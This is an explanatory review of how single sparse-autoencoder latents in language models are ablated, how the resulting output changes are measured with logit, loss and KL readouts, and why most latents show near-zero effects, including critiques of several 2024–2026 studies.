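# Sparse autoencoder latents whose ablation barely changes model outputs

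## What it means to ablate a single latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a word, a language or a grammatical role, and many latents do look meaningful to a person who reads the texts that activate them most strongly. But when researchers switch off one latent at a time and let the rest of the model run, the output changes a good deal for a few latents and very little for most. How to interpret this depends on what switching off a latent does to the model and on the scale used to judge the change.

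### The activation and its parts

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still often use, this vector has 768 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probability of each possible next token. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

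An SAE works at one chosen place in the model, often the residual stream after a particular layer. Call the vector there $x$. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its decomposition with an explicit remainder:

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, which is zero for most latents at most tokens. A latent fires at a token when its activation is not zero. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant vector. The sum plus $b$ is the reconstruction, usually written $\hat{x}$, and the reconstruction error $e$ is defined as $x - \hat{x}$. The equation therefore holds exactly for any SAE, but a bad one has a large $e$. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of $x$.

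To compute the activations, the encoder multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives one raw score per latent, then applies an activation rule that sets most of the scores to zero. The oldest rule, ReLU, zeroes only the negative scores, so researchers add a training penalty on the summed size of the activations to keep fewer of them nonzero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores at each token and zeroes the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own positive threshold, leaves scores above it unchanged and zeroes those below it. For example, if four latents have raw scores of −1, 0.4, 2 and 5, ReLU keeps the three positive scores, while TopK with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 both keep only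 the 2 and the 5. If the thresholds were 3, JumpReLU would keep only the 5, but TopK would still keep two scores.

The choice of rule affects how much an ablation removes. The penalty used with ReLU pushes all activations towards zero, including those of latents that should fire strongly. Gao and colleagues checked this by holding the set of firing latents fixed and re-fitting their activations for the best reconstruction. The activations rose on average in ReLU models but not in TopK models. When $a_i$ is too small, part of what the latent represents ends up in $e$, so zeroing the latent removes less than it should.

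Zeroing a latent has no effect at a token where it isn't firing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) closely examines one SAE from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. This SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 (the average number of latents that fire at a token) of 59, so more than 99% of its latents are inactive at a typical token. Ablating a dead latent, which never fires on any text, also has no effect. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in some dictionaries when they took no steps to prevent it, and 7% in their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, when they did. The puzzling cases are near-null latents, which do fire but whose removal barely changes the output.

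### Taking one latent out

Chanin and colleagues describe the procedure as an algorithm. It inserts the SAE and its error term into the model's computation, then records a single chosen number from the output for a test prompt. At each token of interest, it sets one latent's activation to zero, runs the remaining layers, records how much the number changes, and restores the activation before moving to the next latent.

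Because the error term stays in place, the procedure comes down to a subtraction. With latent $i$ at zero and everything else untouched, the later layers receive

$$x' = \sum_{j \neq i} a_j d_j + b + e = x - a_i d_i$$

The other terms don't change, so the intervention only subtracts one vector, $a_i d_i$, from the residual stream. The SAE has to be run only to compute $a_i$. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) defines ablation directly in this form, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also treats it as an edit along the decoder direction that keeps the SAE's reconstruction error.

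Ablating latent $i$ subtracts $a_i d_i$ from the activation vector. The encoder does not run again on the edited vector, so no other latent becomes active in its place, even under TopK. The other latents and $e$ keep their old values, and if either contains some of what latent $i$ contains, the later layers still receive it. The size of the edit is $a_i$ times the length of $d_i$, so the same procedure can be a much stronger intervention for one latent than for another. In Noël's experiments on Gemma models, the median length of the removed vector was 3.60 among the tenth of latents that fire least often and 14.76 among the tenth that fire most often.

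Papers also differ in which tokens they ablate a latent at. Noël subtracts the vector at one token and measures the output there and, in some experiments, one and three tokens later. Guo and colleagues subtract it at every token of the prompt except the first. Both count as zero-ablating one latent, but if the latent fires at several tokens after the first, Guo and colleagues remove all of those contributions and Noël removes only one.

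Another way to ablate a latent leaves out $e$. The reconstruction replaces the activation, with the latent set to zero, so later layers receive $\hat{x} - a_i d_i$, which equals $x - e - a_i d_i$. Comparing this output with the untouched model's mixes the effect of ablating the latent with the effect of losing $e$, and the second may well be larger. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Marks and colleagues likewise found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted Pythia-70M.

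A more careful version compares the ablated reconstruction with the intact reconstruction, so the two inputs again differ by exactly $a_i d_i$. But the later layers are non-linear, and both inputs are built from a reconstruction that the model would not have produced by itself. The measured effect may therefore differ from the effect in the real model, and there is no general rule for which is larger. Keeping the error term avoids this problem because the model's output is then unchanged when no latent is ablated. Chanin and colleagues include the error term for this reason, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also follows the approach of Marks and colleagues in its SAE experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

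Mean-ablation replaces $a_i$ with a reference value $r$, usually the latent's average activation over some set of texts, so the edit becomes $(r - a_i)d_i$. For a latent that fires rarely, this is nearly the same as zero-ablation. If the latent fires at 1% of tokens with an activation of 10 each time, its mean is 0.1, so where it fires, mean-ablation removes 9.9 units of the direction and zero-ablation removes 10. If it fires at half of all tokens with the same activation, its mean is 5, so mean-ablation removes only 5 units where it fires and adds 5 where it is silent. Zero-ablation tests whether the output depends on the latent's contribution being there at all, while mean-ablation tests whether it depends on this token's activation differing from the usual one.

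### Reading the change

Ablating a single latent changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of numbers or more, so researchers have to summarize the change. The simplest metric is the change in one logit. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study latents that respond to one token and measure how far that token's logit falls when they zero the latent. Others use a difference between logits. Chanin and colleagues prompt a model to name the first letter of a word, then subtract the average logit of the 25 wrong letters from the logit of the right one.

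Unlike a single logit, a difference between two logits does not change when an ablation shifts every logit equally. An ablation that lowered every logit by 0.5 would lower a single-logit readout by 0.5 but leave every probability unchanged. Gao and colleagues correct for such shifts by subtracting the median change over the vocabulary before they count how many tokens an ablation affects.

The second common readout is the change in loss. A language model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Ablation raises the loss when it makes that token less likely and lowers it when it makes that token more likely, so these changes partly cancel when averaged over many tokens.

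The third readout, KL divergence, ignores which token came next and compares the two distributions as wholes. With $p$ for the next-token probabilities before the ablation and $p'$ for those after it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also equals the average change in loss if the next token were drawn from the model's original distribution, so it already includes the cancellation just described.

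For small changes KL follows a simple rule, and much of the disagreement between readouts comes from it. Let $\delta_k$ be the change that the ablation makes to logit $k$. Writing out the softmax for $p$ and $p'$ and taking the ratio gives $\log (p_k/p'_k) = \log \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \delta_k$, and averaging over $p$ gives an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j p_j \delta_j$$

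When the $\delta_j$ are small one can expand the exponential and the logarithm to second order. The terms of first order cancel, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_j p_j \delta_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j \delta_j\Big)^2\Big]$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. A uniform shift has no variance, so the formula correctly gives a KL of zero. If only one logit changes, by $\delta$, and its token originally had probability $p$, the formula becomes $\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$, where $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the indicator for sampling that token.

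Suppose a model has only two candidates for the next token, "is" with probability 0.7 and "are" with 0.3, and an ablation lowers the logit of "is". A drop of 0.1 takes its probability from 0.7 to about 0.68, and the KL is about 0.001. If the next token is "is", the loss rises by 0.031. If it is "are", the loss falls by 0.069. The KL is the average of these two changes, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, and it is much smaller than either because they almost cancel. A drop of 1.0, ten times as large, takes the probability to 0.46 and makes the KL about a hundred times as large, at about 0.116.

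| Probability of "is" | Logit lowered by | New probability | KL, exact | KL, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.462 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

In the last row, the model is nearly certain, so little probability can move. The same one-logit drop gives a KL more than a hundred times smaller than at 0.7.

So ablating one latent can have a small effect on a logit and a near-zero effect on KL, with both measured correctly. Cho and colleagues count a latent's token as damaged when ablation moves its logit by more than 0.1, which corresponds to a KL of 0.001 in the table's first row. Many of their latents have smaller effects than that. For latents that respond to ordinary nouns, the largest group in their sample, the average change was −0.063. If no other logit moved, a change of that size would give a KL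 of at most 0.0005, reached when the model gives the token a probability of one half. In practice an ablation moves many logits and the KL can be larger, but a threshold on KL and a threshold on a logit will still classify different latents as near-null.

### Why researchers ablate latents at all

Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at when it fires. They collect the texts that activate it most strongly, or rank latents by how closely their activations follow some behaviour and name the top-ranked one. This shows that the activation contains the information, but not that later layers use it.

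In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They used a statistical method to select the 39 latents whose activations were most informative for the task, then zero-ablated some of them. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long as the top-ranked latent's. They picked this illustration after the main analysis, but the wider pattern agrees with it. Across four pairs of model and SAE, they regressed the output on a latent's activation and used this linear probe to predict the effect of ablating the latent. Among ablations that had any effect, the probe predicted the direction correctly in 17–35% of cases, while the model's own gradient, which measures how the output responds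 to a small change in the activation, did so in 91–97%.

Ordinary text shows how the output varies only across the combinations of activations that ordinary text produces. Subtracting one decoder direction and leaving everything else in place may produce an activation that no prompt produces, and the recorded activations and outputs do not determine what the model does there. Finding out requires intervening, or at least taking the gradient. Interventions often show little effect. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), a study of models trained on grammar-generated artificial languages, reports that "the bulk of features have no causal effects" under the standard SAE methods.

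The literature offers four explanations for why ablating a latent that fires and looks meaningful may barely change the output, and more than one may apply to the same latent. First, the choice of token, readout or baseline may hide a real effect. Second, several latents may share the effect, so the remaining ones still supply it after the ablation. Third, the latent may record something present in the activation that no later layer uses. Fourth, the reconstruction error $e$ may hold part of the same content, which stays in the residual stream because the ablation leaves $e$ in place.

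## How ablation effects are distributed across a dictionary

Whether latents with near-zero ablation effects need a special explanation depends partly on how effects are distributed across the whole dictionary. If effects shrink gradually from large to small, many latents will have effects close to zero without forming a separate group.

Ablating a single latent can have a large effect on one measure and hardly any on others. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a French-specific latent in Gemma 3. Ablating it suppresses the model's production of French, but the model still understands French and does as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

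Averaging over ordinary text can make the effect of ablating a latent look small when that effect is concentrated on a few tokens. If 1% of tokens are French and the ablation raises the loss only on those tokens, by 2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the average loss rises by only 0.02 nats. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing the two latents most specific to a language raised the loss much more on text in that language than on text in others.

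Some latents that look as relevant as others have very little effect when ablated. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched for latents involved in translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and tested 22 that turned up in all four of its search settings. Ablating a real translation latent should lower translation quality, and amplifying it should raise it. Only one latent in each model consistently had both effects. Six others, from layers 4 to 16, changed chrF++ (a score for how closely a translation matches a reference) by less than one point when ablated. Ablating another, at layer 12, lowered the score by 8 to 15 points, but amplifying it also lowered the score.

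Researchers found all of these latents by searching for something specific, so the latents can't show what a typical one does. That requires ablating every latent in a dictionary or a large sample of them.

### What exact ablation shows

Few such measurements exist, and an obvious reason is the amount of compute they take. Each latent has to be ablated in a separate run of the later layers on every text where it fires. With 16,384 latents and 200 prompts, that could mean over three million runs.

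In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and ablated every live latent. Their dictionaries are small, with four latents per residual stream dimension, or 3,072 in GPT-2. They removed each latent from the SAE's reconstruction and compared the loss with that of the intact reconstruction, over about 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, ablating one of the 50 latents with the largest effects raises the loss by 0.097 nats on average. Ablating one of the most damaging latents can raise perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.16 nats.

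Many of these top latents have large effects because ablating one stops it from cancelling parts of other latents. In the middle layers of these models, a single direction in the residual stream holds 70–99.9% of the variance, because a few entries take enormous values at certain tokens. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction with several latents that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, provided that the parts pointing elsewhere cancel. Without one of these latents, the vector passed to later layers has an error in a new direction. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent that points away from the dominant direction. In four of the models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

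This group contains about 1% of the live latents but accounts for 2 to 66 times that share of the total effect. The two lowest values come from the Gemma models. If the group is exactly 1% of the latents, 66 times its share is about two thirds of the total effect. The group's membership depends on the random seed. In five of the models, 43.5–48 of the top 50 latents had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different seed, compared with an expected 19–27 for 50 random latents.

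Delisle and Tan then removed every latent noticeably aligned with the dominant direction and ranked the rest again. In GPT-2, this excluded 2.3% of the live latents and cut the mean effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean fell only from 0.018 to 0.015 nats. The largest ablation effects in GPT-2 therefore come mostly from how the SAE happened to reconstruct one direction, and they are weak evidence that a latent represents something the model uses.

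Noël sampled 300 latents from each of nine Gemma Scope dictionaries and measured the KL divergence caused by ablating each latent. The dictionaries cover two depths, three widths and L0 values from 22 to 445. The 15 latents with the largest effects, 5% of the sample, accounted for 36–73% of the total KL. The largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median. Noël measured each latent where it fires most strongly, which affects these numbers. Even there, ablation changed the model's most likely next token in only 1.7–11% of measurements.

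Very few latents produce these tails. In a comparison of 240 latents from one dictionary with a control, the variances of the effects differed by a factor of 42.1. Removing the latent with the largest effect cut the factor to 7.2 and left the ratio of the medians unchanged. The strongest latent that Noël found promotes the letter "k" in the output and has twelve times the effect of the second strongest. A sample of a few hundred latents may or may not include one like it, so means and totals from such samples are unreliable.

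The largest exact sample is the 26,594 single-token latents of Cho and colleagues, drawn from six models. Ablation moved the token's logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers and digits, 38% of those for function words such as "the", 13% of those for nouns and 9% of those for abbreviations. The share also differs between dictionaries. Of 2,872 such latents in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, 69.7% passed the same threshold. But latents that respond to a single token are a special case, and the effect was measured on that token's own logit, where one would expect it to be largest.

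None of these experiments ablates every latent in a large public dictionary. In all of them, a small share of latents accounts for much of the total effect, but none gives a full histogram showing where the near-null latents begin.

### Why products give skewed effects

A skewed distribution can arise without anything special about the latents at the bottom. The approximation for small KL from the previous section helps to show why. It is half the variance of the logit changes, which for a small edit are proportional to $a_i$, so

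$$\mathrm{KL}_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_i^2\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the sensitivity of the output, defined as the variance of the logit changes caused by removing one unit of the direction $d_i$. The average effect of ablating a latent over all tokens is its firing rate times its average effect on the tokens where the latent fires. If the squared activation and the sensitivity are independent across those tokens, the average effect over all tokens is the product of the firing rate, the mean squared activation when the latent fires, and the mean sensitivity on those tokens.

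*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested the part of this formula that applies at a single token. It ran 303 exact ablations of 57 latents from a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. It predicted each KL beforehand from the size of the removed vector and the sensitivity of the output, using a second-order approximation equivalent to the one above. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 for the activation alone. The experiment didn't sample its latents at random, but it supports the view that size and sensitivity together determine a single ablation's KL.

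Multiplying varying quantities produces a skewed distribution because their logarithms add. Suppose each of the three factors typically varies across latents by a multiple of about 3.2 in either direction, a standard deviation of 1.15 in natural logarithms. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the log effect is $\sqrt{3 \times 1.15^2} \approx 2$. If the factors are positively correlated, it is larger. Noël found one such correlation, between how often a latent fires and the length of the vector that ablating it removes.

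A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm is normally distributed. Sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, so products of many independent positive factors tend towards a lognormal one. Three factors are too few to guarantee a lognormal shape, but they are enough to produce a long tail.

The mean of a lognormal distribution with log standard deviation $\sigma$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, or about 7.4 times for $\sigma = 2$. Weighting each latent by its effect shifts the normal distribution of log effects up by $\sigma$ standard deviations without changing its width. For $\sigma = 2$, the weighted distribution is therefore centred 2 standard deviations above the original median. The top 1% of latents starts 2.33 standard deviations above that median, which is only 0.33 above the new centre. About 37% of the weighted distribution lies beyond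 this cut-off, so the top 1% of latents holds about 37% of the total effect.

By the same calculation, the bottom half of the latents account for about 2.3% of the total effect, and 84% of latents have an effect below the mean. Ablating latents at random from this distribution would produce mostly small effects and an occasional large one, even though the distribution has a single peak and contains no special class of latents. A second peak or a gap in the histogram of log effects would be evidence for a separate class of near-null latents. Latents that never fire on the test text must be removed before taking logs, because their effect is zero and zero has no logarithm.

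Ablation effects also look more skewed when measured by KL than by logit change, because KL is roughly quadratic in small logit changes. If logit changes are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, the corresponding KL values have a log standard deviation of about 2. The top 1% of latents would then account for about 9% of the total logit change and 37% of the total KL.

### Telling a power law from a lognormal

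The other common model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the share of latents with an effect larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 1$, doubling $x$ anywhere in the tail halves the share. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this share falls along a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, whereas for a lognormal the curve gets steeper as $x$ grows.

On a log-log plot, the tail of a lognormal distribution bends only gently when the log standard deviation $\sigma$ is large. With $\sigma = 2$, the local slope is about 1.0 at the edge of the top 5%, 1.3 at the top 1% and 1.7 at the top 0.1%. A sample of 300 latents has about three in the top 1% and usually none in the top 0.1%, so its plot can look straight even if the true distribution is lognormal.

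A better test is to fit both distributions by maximum likelihood to the effects above the same cut-off and compare their total log-likelihoods. The difference should be several times its standard error to justify preferring either distribution. This takes thousands of latents, because only the largest effects distinguish the two distributions.

Noël's summary figures are compatible with both a lognormal and a power law. For a lognormal, a maximum of 33 to 464 times the median in a sample of 300 corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 1.2 to 2.2, and a top-5% share of 36–73% corresponds to about 1.3 to 2.3. For a power law, the same two ranges imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.9 to 1.5 and 1.1 to 1.5, respectively. These conversions are rough, since the ends of the two ranges need not come from the same dictionaries.

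The choice between a lognormal and a power law affects how far one can trust an average. A lognormal has a finite mean and variance, although a small sample may estimate them badly. A power law with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 has infinite variance, so the sample variance keeps jumping as latents with larger effects are sampled. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite and the sample mean jumps in the same way. A real dictionary has a finite number of latents, so its total effect is finite, but a sample of a few hundred would estimate it poorly. The choice has little bearing on near-null latents because it concerns only the upper end of the distribution.

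### Effective numbers

A participation ratio summarizes concentration without a threshold. For effects $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of the squared effects. It equals $n$ if all $n$ latents have the same effect, and 1 if one latent has all the effect. In a dictionary with 10 latents that have an effect of 1 and 990 that have an effect of 0.001, the sum is 10.99 and the sum of squares is about 10.001, so the ratio is about 12. The 990 small latents are 99% of the dictionary and have 9% of the total effect, but they raise the ratio only from 10 to 12. With 9,900 small latents, it would be about 40. A low participation ratio therefore means that a few latents dominate, but it doesn't mean that the rest have no effect.

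Gao and colleagues used the same formula to measure the fraction of output tokens that ablating one latent effectively changes. They ablated one latent at a time and recorded the change in every vocabulary token's logit, at the ablated position and at later ones. They then computed the participation ratio of the absolute changes and divided it by the number of changes. In their GPT-2 experiments, SAEs that let more latents fire per token had sparser effects, until the trend reversed at 512 latents per token, close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

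The fraction of logits that an ablation changes doesn't depend on how large the changes are. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an ablation changes one logit at one position, the fraction is 1 in 50,000 whether the logit falls by 5 or by 0.00005. A near-null latent can therefore have a very sparse effect, and a latent with a large effect can have a dense one. Finding that effects are sparse in this sense is evidence of how specific each ablation is, not of what share of the latents matters.

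### Counting influential latents as the dictionary grows

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, made the most direct attempt to count the latents that matter. They scored every latent in seven Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens. The dictionaries had similar L0 and ranged in width from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number whose score passed a fixed threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35.

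| Dictionary width | Latents above the threshold | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.00% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

The participation ratio of the scores stayed near 280 at every width. If the scores of the $n$ firing latents were lognormal with log standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected participation ratio in a large sample would be $n e^{-\sigma^2}$. A ratio of 280 would then require $\sigma$ to be about 2.0 for 15,973 latents and about 2.6 for 249,566. The required values are somewhat higher in small samples. Under this assumption, the wider dictionary adds many latents with small scores and the distribution becomes more skewed.

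Sarkar and Deka conclude that extra width mostly adds latents that represent something without influencing the output. Several details of the method weaken this.

The first row of the table follows from how Sarkar and Deka set the threshold. They put it at the 98th percentile of the scores in the narrowest dictionary, so 2% of its latents, or 328, had to pass. Setting a new threshold the same way gave 328 again for Gemma-2-9B and 2,622, also 2%, for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B. The claim that about 98% of firing latents are inert in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B follows from this choice too, because nearly all latents in those two dictionaries fire. Only the change across widths, where the threshold stays fixed, is an empirical result.

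That change also depends on the threshold. The count grows by a factor of 4.35 at the original threshold, 3.10 at three times that value, and 4.43 at ten times. At 0.3 times the original it grows by a factor of 12.26, and at 0.1 times by a factor of 21.42, which is faster than the number of firing latents. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that growth should stay below a factor of 10 for at least four of the five thresholds, and they report that the test failed. They attribute the failure to noise among the low scores. But near-null latents have low scores, so the sweep can't show whether the new latents in wide dictionaries have small effects or none. An appendix gives growth factors of 4.0–4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12.26 at 0.3 times the original.

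The sweep's result also depends on matching L0. In Gemma Scope's standard dictionaries, where L0 varies with width, the count above the threshold rises from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka treat this as a distortion, because latents get higher scores when more of them fire. If they are right, the count depends on how much the dictionary fires as well as how much the model uses. In another control, they replaced the trained encoder with a random one. Nearly every latent then fired, and 3,040 passed the threshold.

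Another problem is that each score depends on the run used to compute its gradient as well as on the latent. The scores come from attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention, without performing it, by multiplying a latent's activation by the gradient of a loss. The loss here is the KL divergence between a clean run and a changed one. This KL is at its minimum at the clean activation, where its gradient is zero, so a useful gradient has to come from a run that already differs from the clean one.

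Sarkar and Deka validated the scores on 1,000 random latents from the narrowest dictionary. The rank correlation with exact activation patching, which generally swaps in an activation from another input, was 0.838, and it was above 0.95 among the top 5% of latents. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, and the latter is not significantly different from zero. The p-value of 0.01 for zero-ablation suggests a sample of roughly fifty latents. The scores may therefore identify the top latents for patching fairly well but only weakly predict the effects of single-latent zero-ablation, the experiment that defines near-null latents.

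The scores also cover only the last token of each prompt, so they leave out any effect that a latent firing on an earlier token has on the output through later layers. Guo and colleagues found 548 pairs of a latent and a task in which zero-ablation had a non-negligible effect, and in 213 of them the latent never fired at the final position.

In an experiment on Pythia-70M, Sarkar and Deka tested whether their scores recover 56 latents from an earlier study of subject–verb agreement by Marks and colleagues. On that study's own prompts, the top 1% of scores included 24 of the 56, the top 2% included 43 and the top 5% included 55. But the score at the 92nd percentile was exactly zero, so at least 92% of the 32,768 latents scored zero, and any lower threshold would select the whole dictionary. A latent can score zero just because it was inactive at the relevant token. When they scored the latents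 on general text instead, they recovered only about 4% of the 56, so a latent that matters for one grammatical task can look uninfluential on ordinary prompts.

Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip in the count at 65,536 latents to splitting, in which two latents share what one used to represent and each falls below the threshold. They hadn't kept the decoder weights, so they compared the latents' scores instead of their decoder directions, and they call this a proxy analysis. Two latents with similar scores may have nothing else in common, so the test can't show that the latents split. The count also falls at a smaller width, 32,768.

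They also fit a curve that levels off at about 1,990 influential latents. The fit uses only the four widest dictionaries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4,225. The count almost doubles between the last two widths, so there is little sign of a plateau. The results still support the narrower claim that, for a fixed and fairly strict threshold and with L0 matched, the number of high-scoring latents grows more slowly than the number that fire.

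### Latents active on one question

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, studied the same question by measuring how ablation changed a model's answers. They used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. The test questions came from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and they kept only those the model answered correctly. For each question, they scored each latent by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output and averaging over the tokens, then ranked the latents with positive scores. They zeroed a group from the top or bottom of the ranking at every token and graded the answers by exact match and F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

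Zeroing the single top-ranked latent left 80.45% of answers exactly right, so for about one question in five, one latent was enough to change the answer. The largest groups contained half as many latents as were active at the last token. Zeroing a top-ranked group of that size left F1 at 43.33, while zeroing a bottom-ranked one left it at 99.66. The bottom-group result is stronger than a series of single ablations would be, because latents zeroed together cannot compensate for one another.

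The experiment by Shu and colleagues doesn't show that half of the active latents have no influence. They set the size of the bottom group using the number of latents active at the last token, but draw its members from all latents with a positive score anywhere in the prompt. That pool is probably much larger when the prompt contains a passage and a question, so the bottom group may be a small fraction of it, made up of latents that fired weakly at a few tokens. They also leave out latents with negative scores. Removing these should raise the probability of the answer, and the effects can be large.

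The readout is also coarse, because an answer stays the same until the ablation changes which words the model picks. Ablating the bottom group may therefore have shifted many probabilities without changing the text. Ranking by average activation alone gave a bottom group that was just as harmless to ablate, with F1 at 99.84, as expected if the bottom latents matter little mainly because they barely fire. The gradient helped find the latents that matter most. Zeroing the top half left F1 at 58.46 when latents were ranked by activation alone, compared with 43.33 under the gradient ranking.

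## The view that near-null effects come from the measurement

A near-zero ablation effect can come from the experiment as well as from the latent, because a poor choice of texts, ablated tokens, recorded output or averaging method can hide a real effect. The latent may not fire at the tokens where researchers look for its effect, or the vector they remove may be short. They may measure an output token that the latent barely influences, or average a large effect at a few tokens with many tiny ones elsewhere.

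If the latent never fired during the test, the result contains no information about it. If the removed vector was short, the result correctly measures a small contribution but leaves open whether the direction would matter if the contribution were larger.

### Latents that stay silent during the test

A test set of 200 texts with 512 tokens each has 102,400 tokens. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 should fire in it about 1.02 times. If the firings are independent, the chance that it never fires is

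$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{102{,}400} \approx e^{-1.024} \approx 0.36$$

So more than a third of such latents would get an effect of exactly zero, however much the model relies on them when they fire. Real firings also come in clusters. A latent for chess openings may fire many times in an article about chess and nowhere else. If a latent with the same overall rate fires four times in every text where it fires at all, it fires in only about one text in 800, and the chance of missing it rises to 77%. Even without clustering, a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once requires about 300,000 tokens, or 585 texts.

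Coverage gets worse as dictionaries get wider. The average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. With an L0 of 59 and 16,384 latents, the average latent fires about 369 times in 102,400 tokens. With the same L0 and 1,048,576 latents, it fires fewer than 6 times. Rates also vary so much that many latents fire far less than the average.

The width comparison by Sarkar and Deka spans that range, but it scores latents only at the last token of each of its 200 prompts. They count a latent as firing if it fires on more than 1 token in 10,000. A latent at that threshold has a 98% chance of being silent at all 200 scored tokens. Some of the gap they report between the number of latents that fire and the number that influence the output could therefore arise because they count firings over far more tokens than they score.

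Cho and colleagues used 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, about 524,000 tokens in total, and excluded latents that fired on fewer than five tokens. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 has about a 40% chance of being excluded. Excluding these latents is better than recording their effect as zero, but it means the results describe only latents that fire often enough to test.

A latent can also fire during the test but be inactive at the token researchers examine. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a latent might fire only on "Turkey". Attention in later layers lets the final position draw on earlier ones, so removing the latent can still change the prediction. Guo and colleagues measured how common this is in 756 latent-task pairs for which a statistical test had linked the latent's activation to the probability of the correct answer. They used the model's gradients to estimate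 how much zero-ablating the latent at every token but the first would change the log-probability of that answer. They treated changes of up to 0.001 standard deviations of this log-probability within the task as negligible.

The 548 pairs mentioned earlier are the ones above that cut-off. In 213 of them (39%), the latent never fires at the final token, and a score that uses only that token predicts no effect for these pairs.

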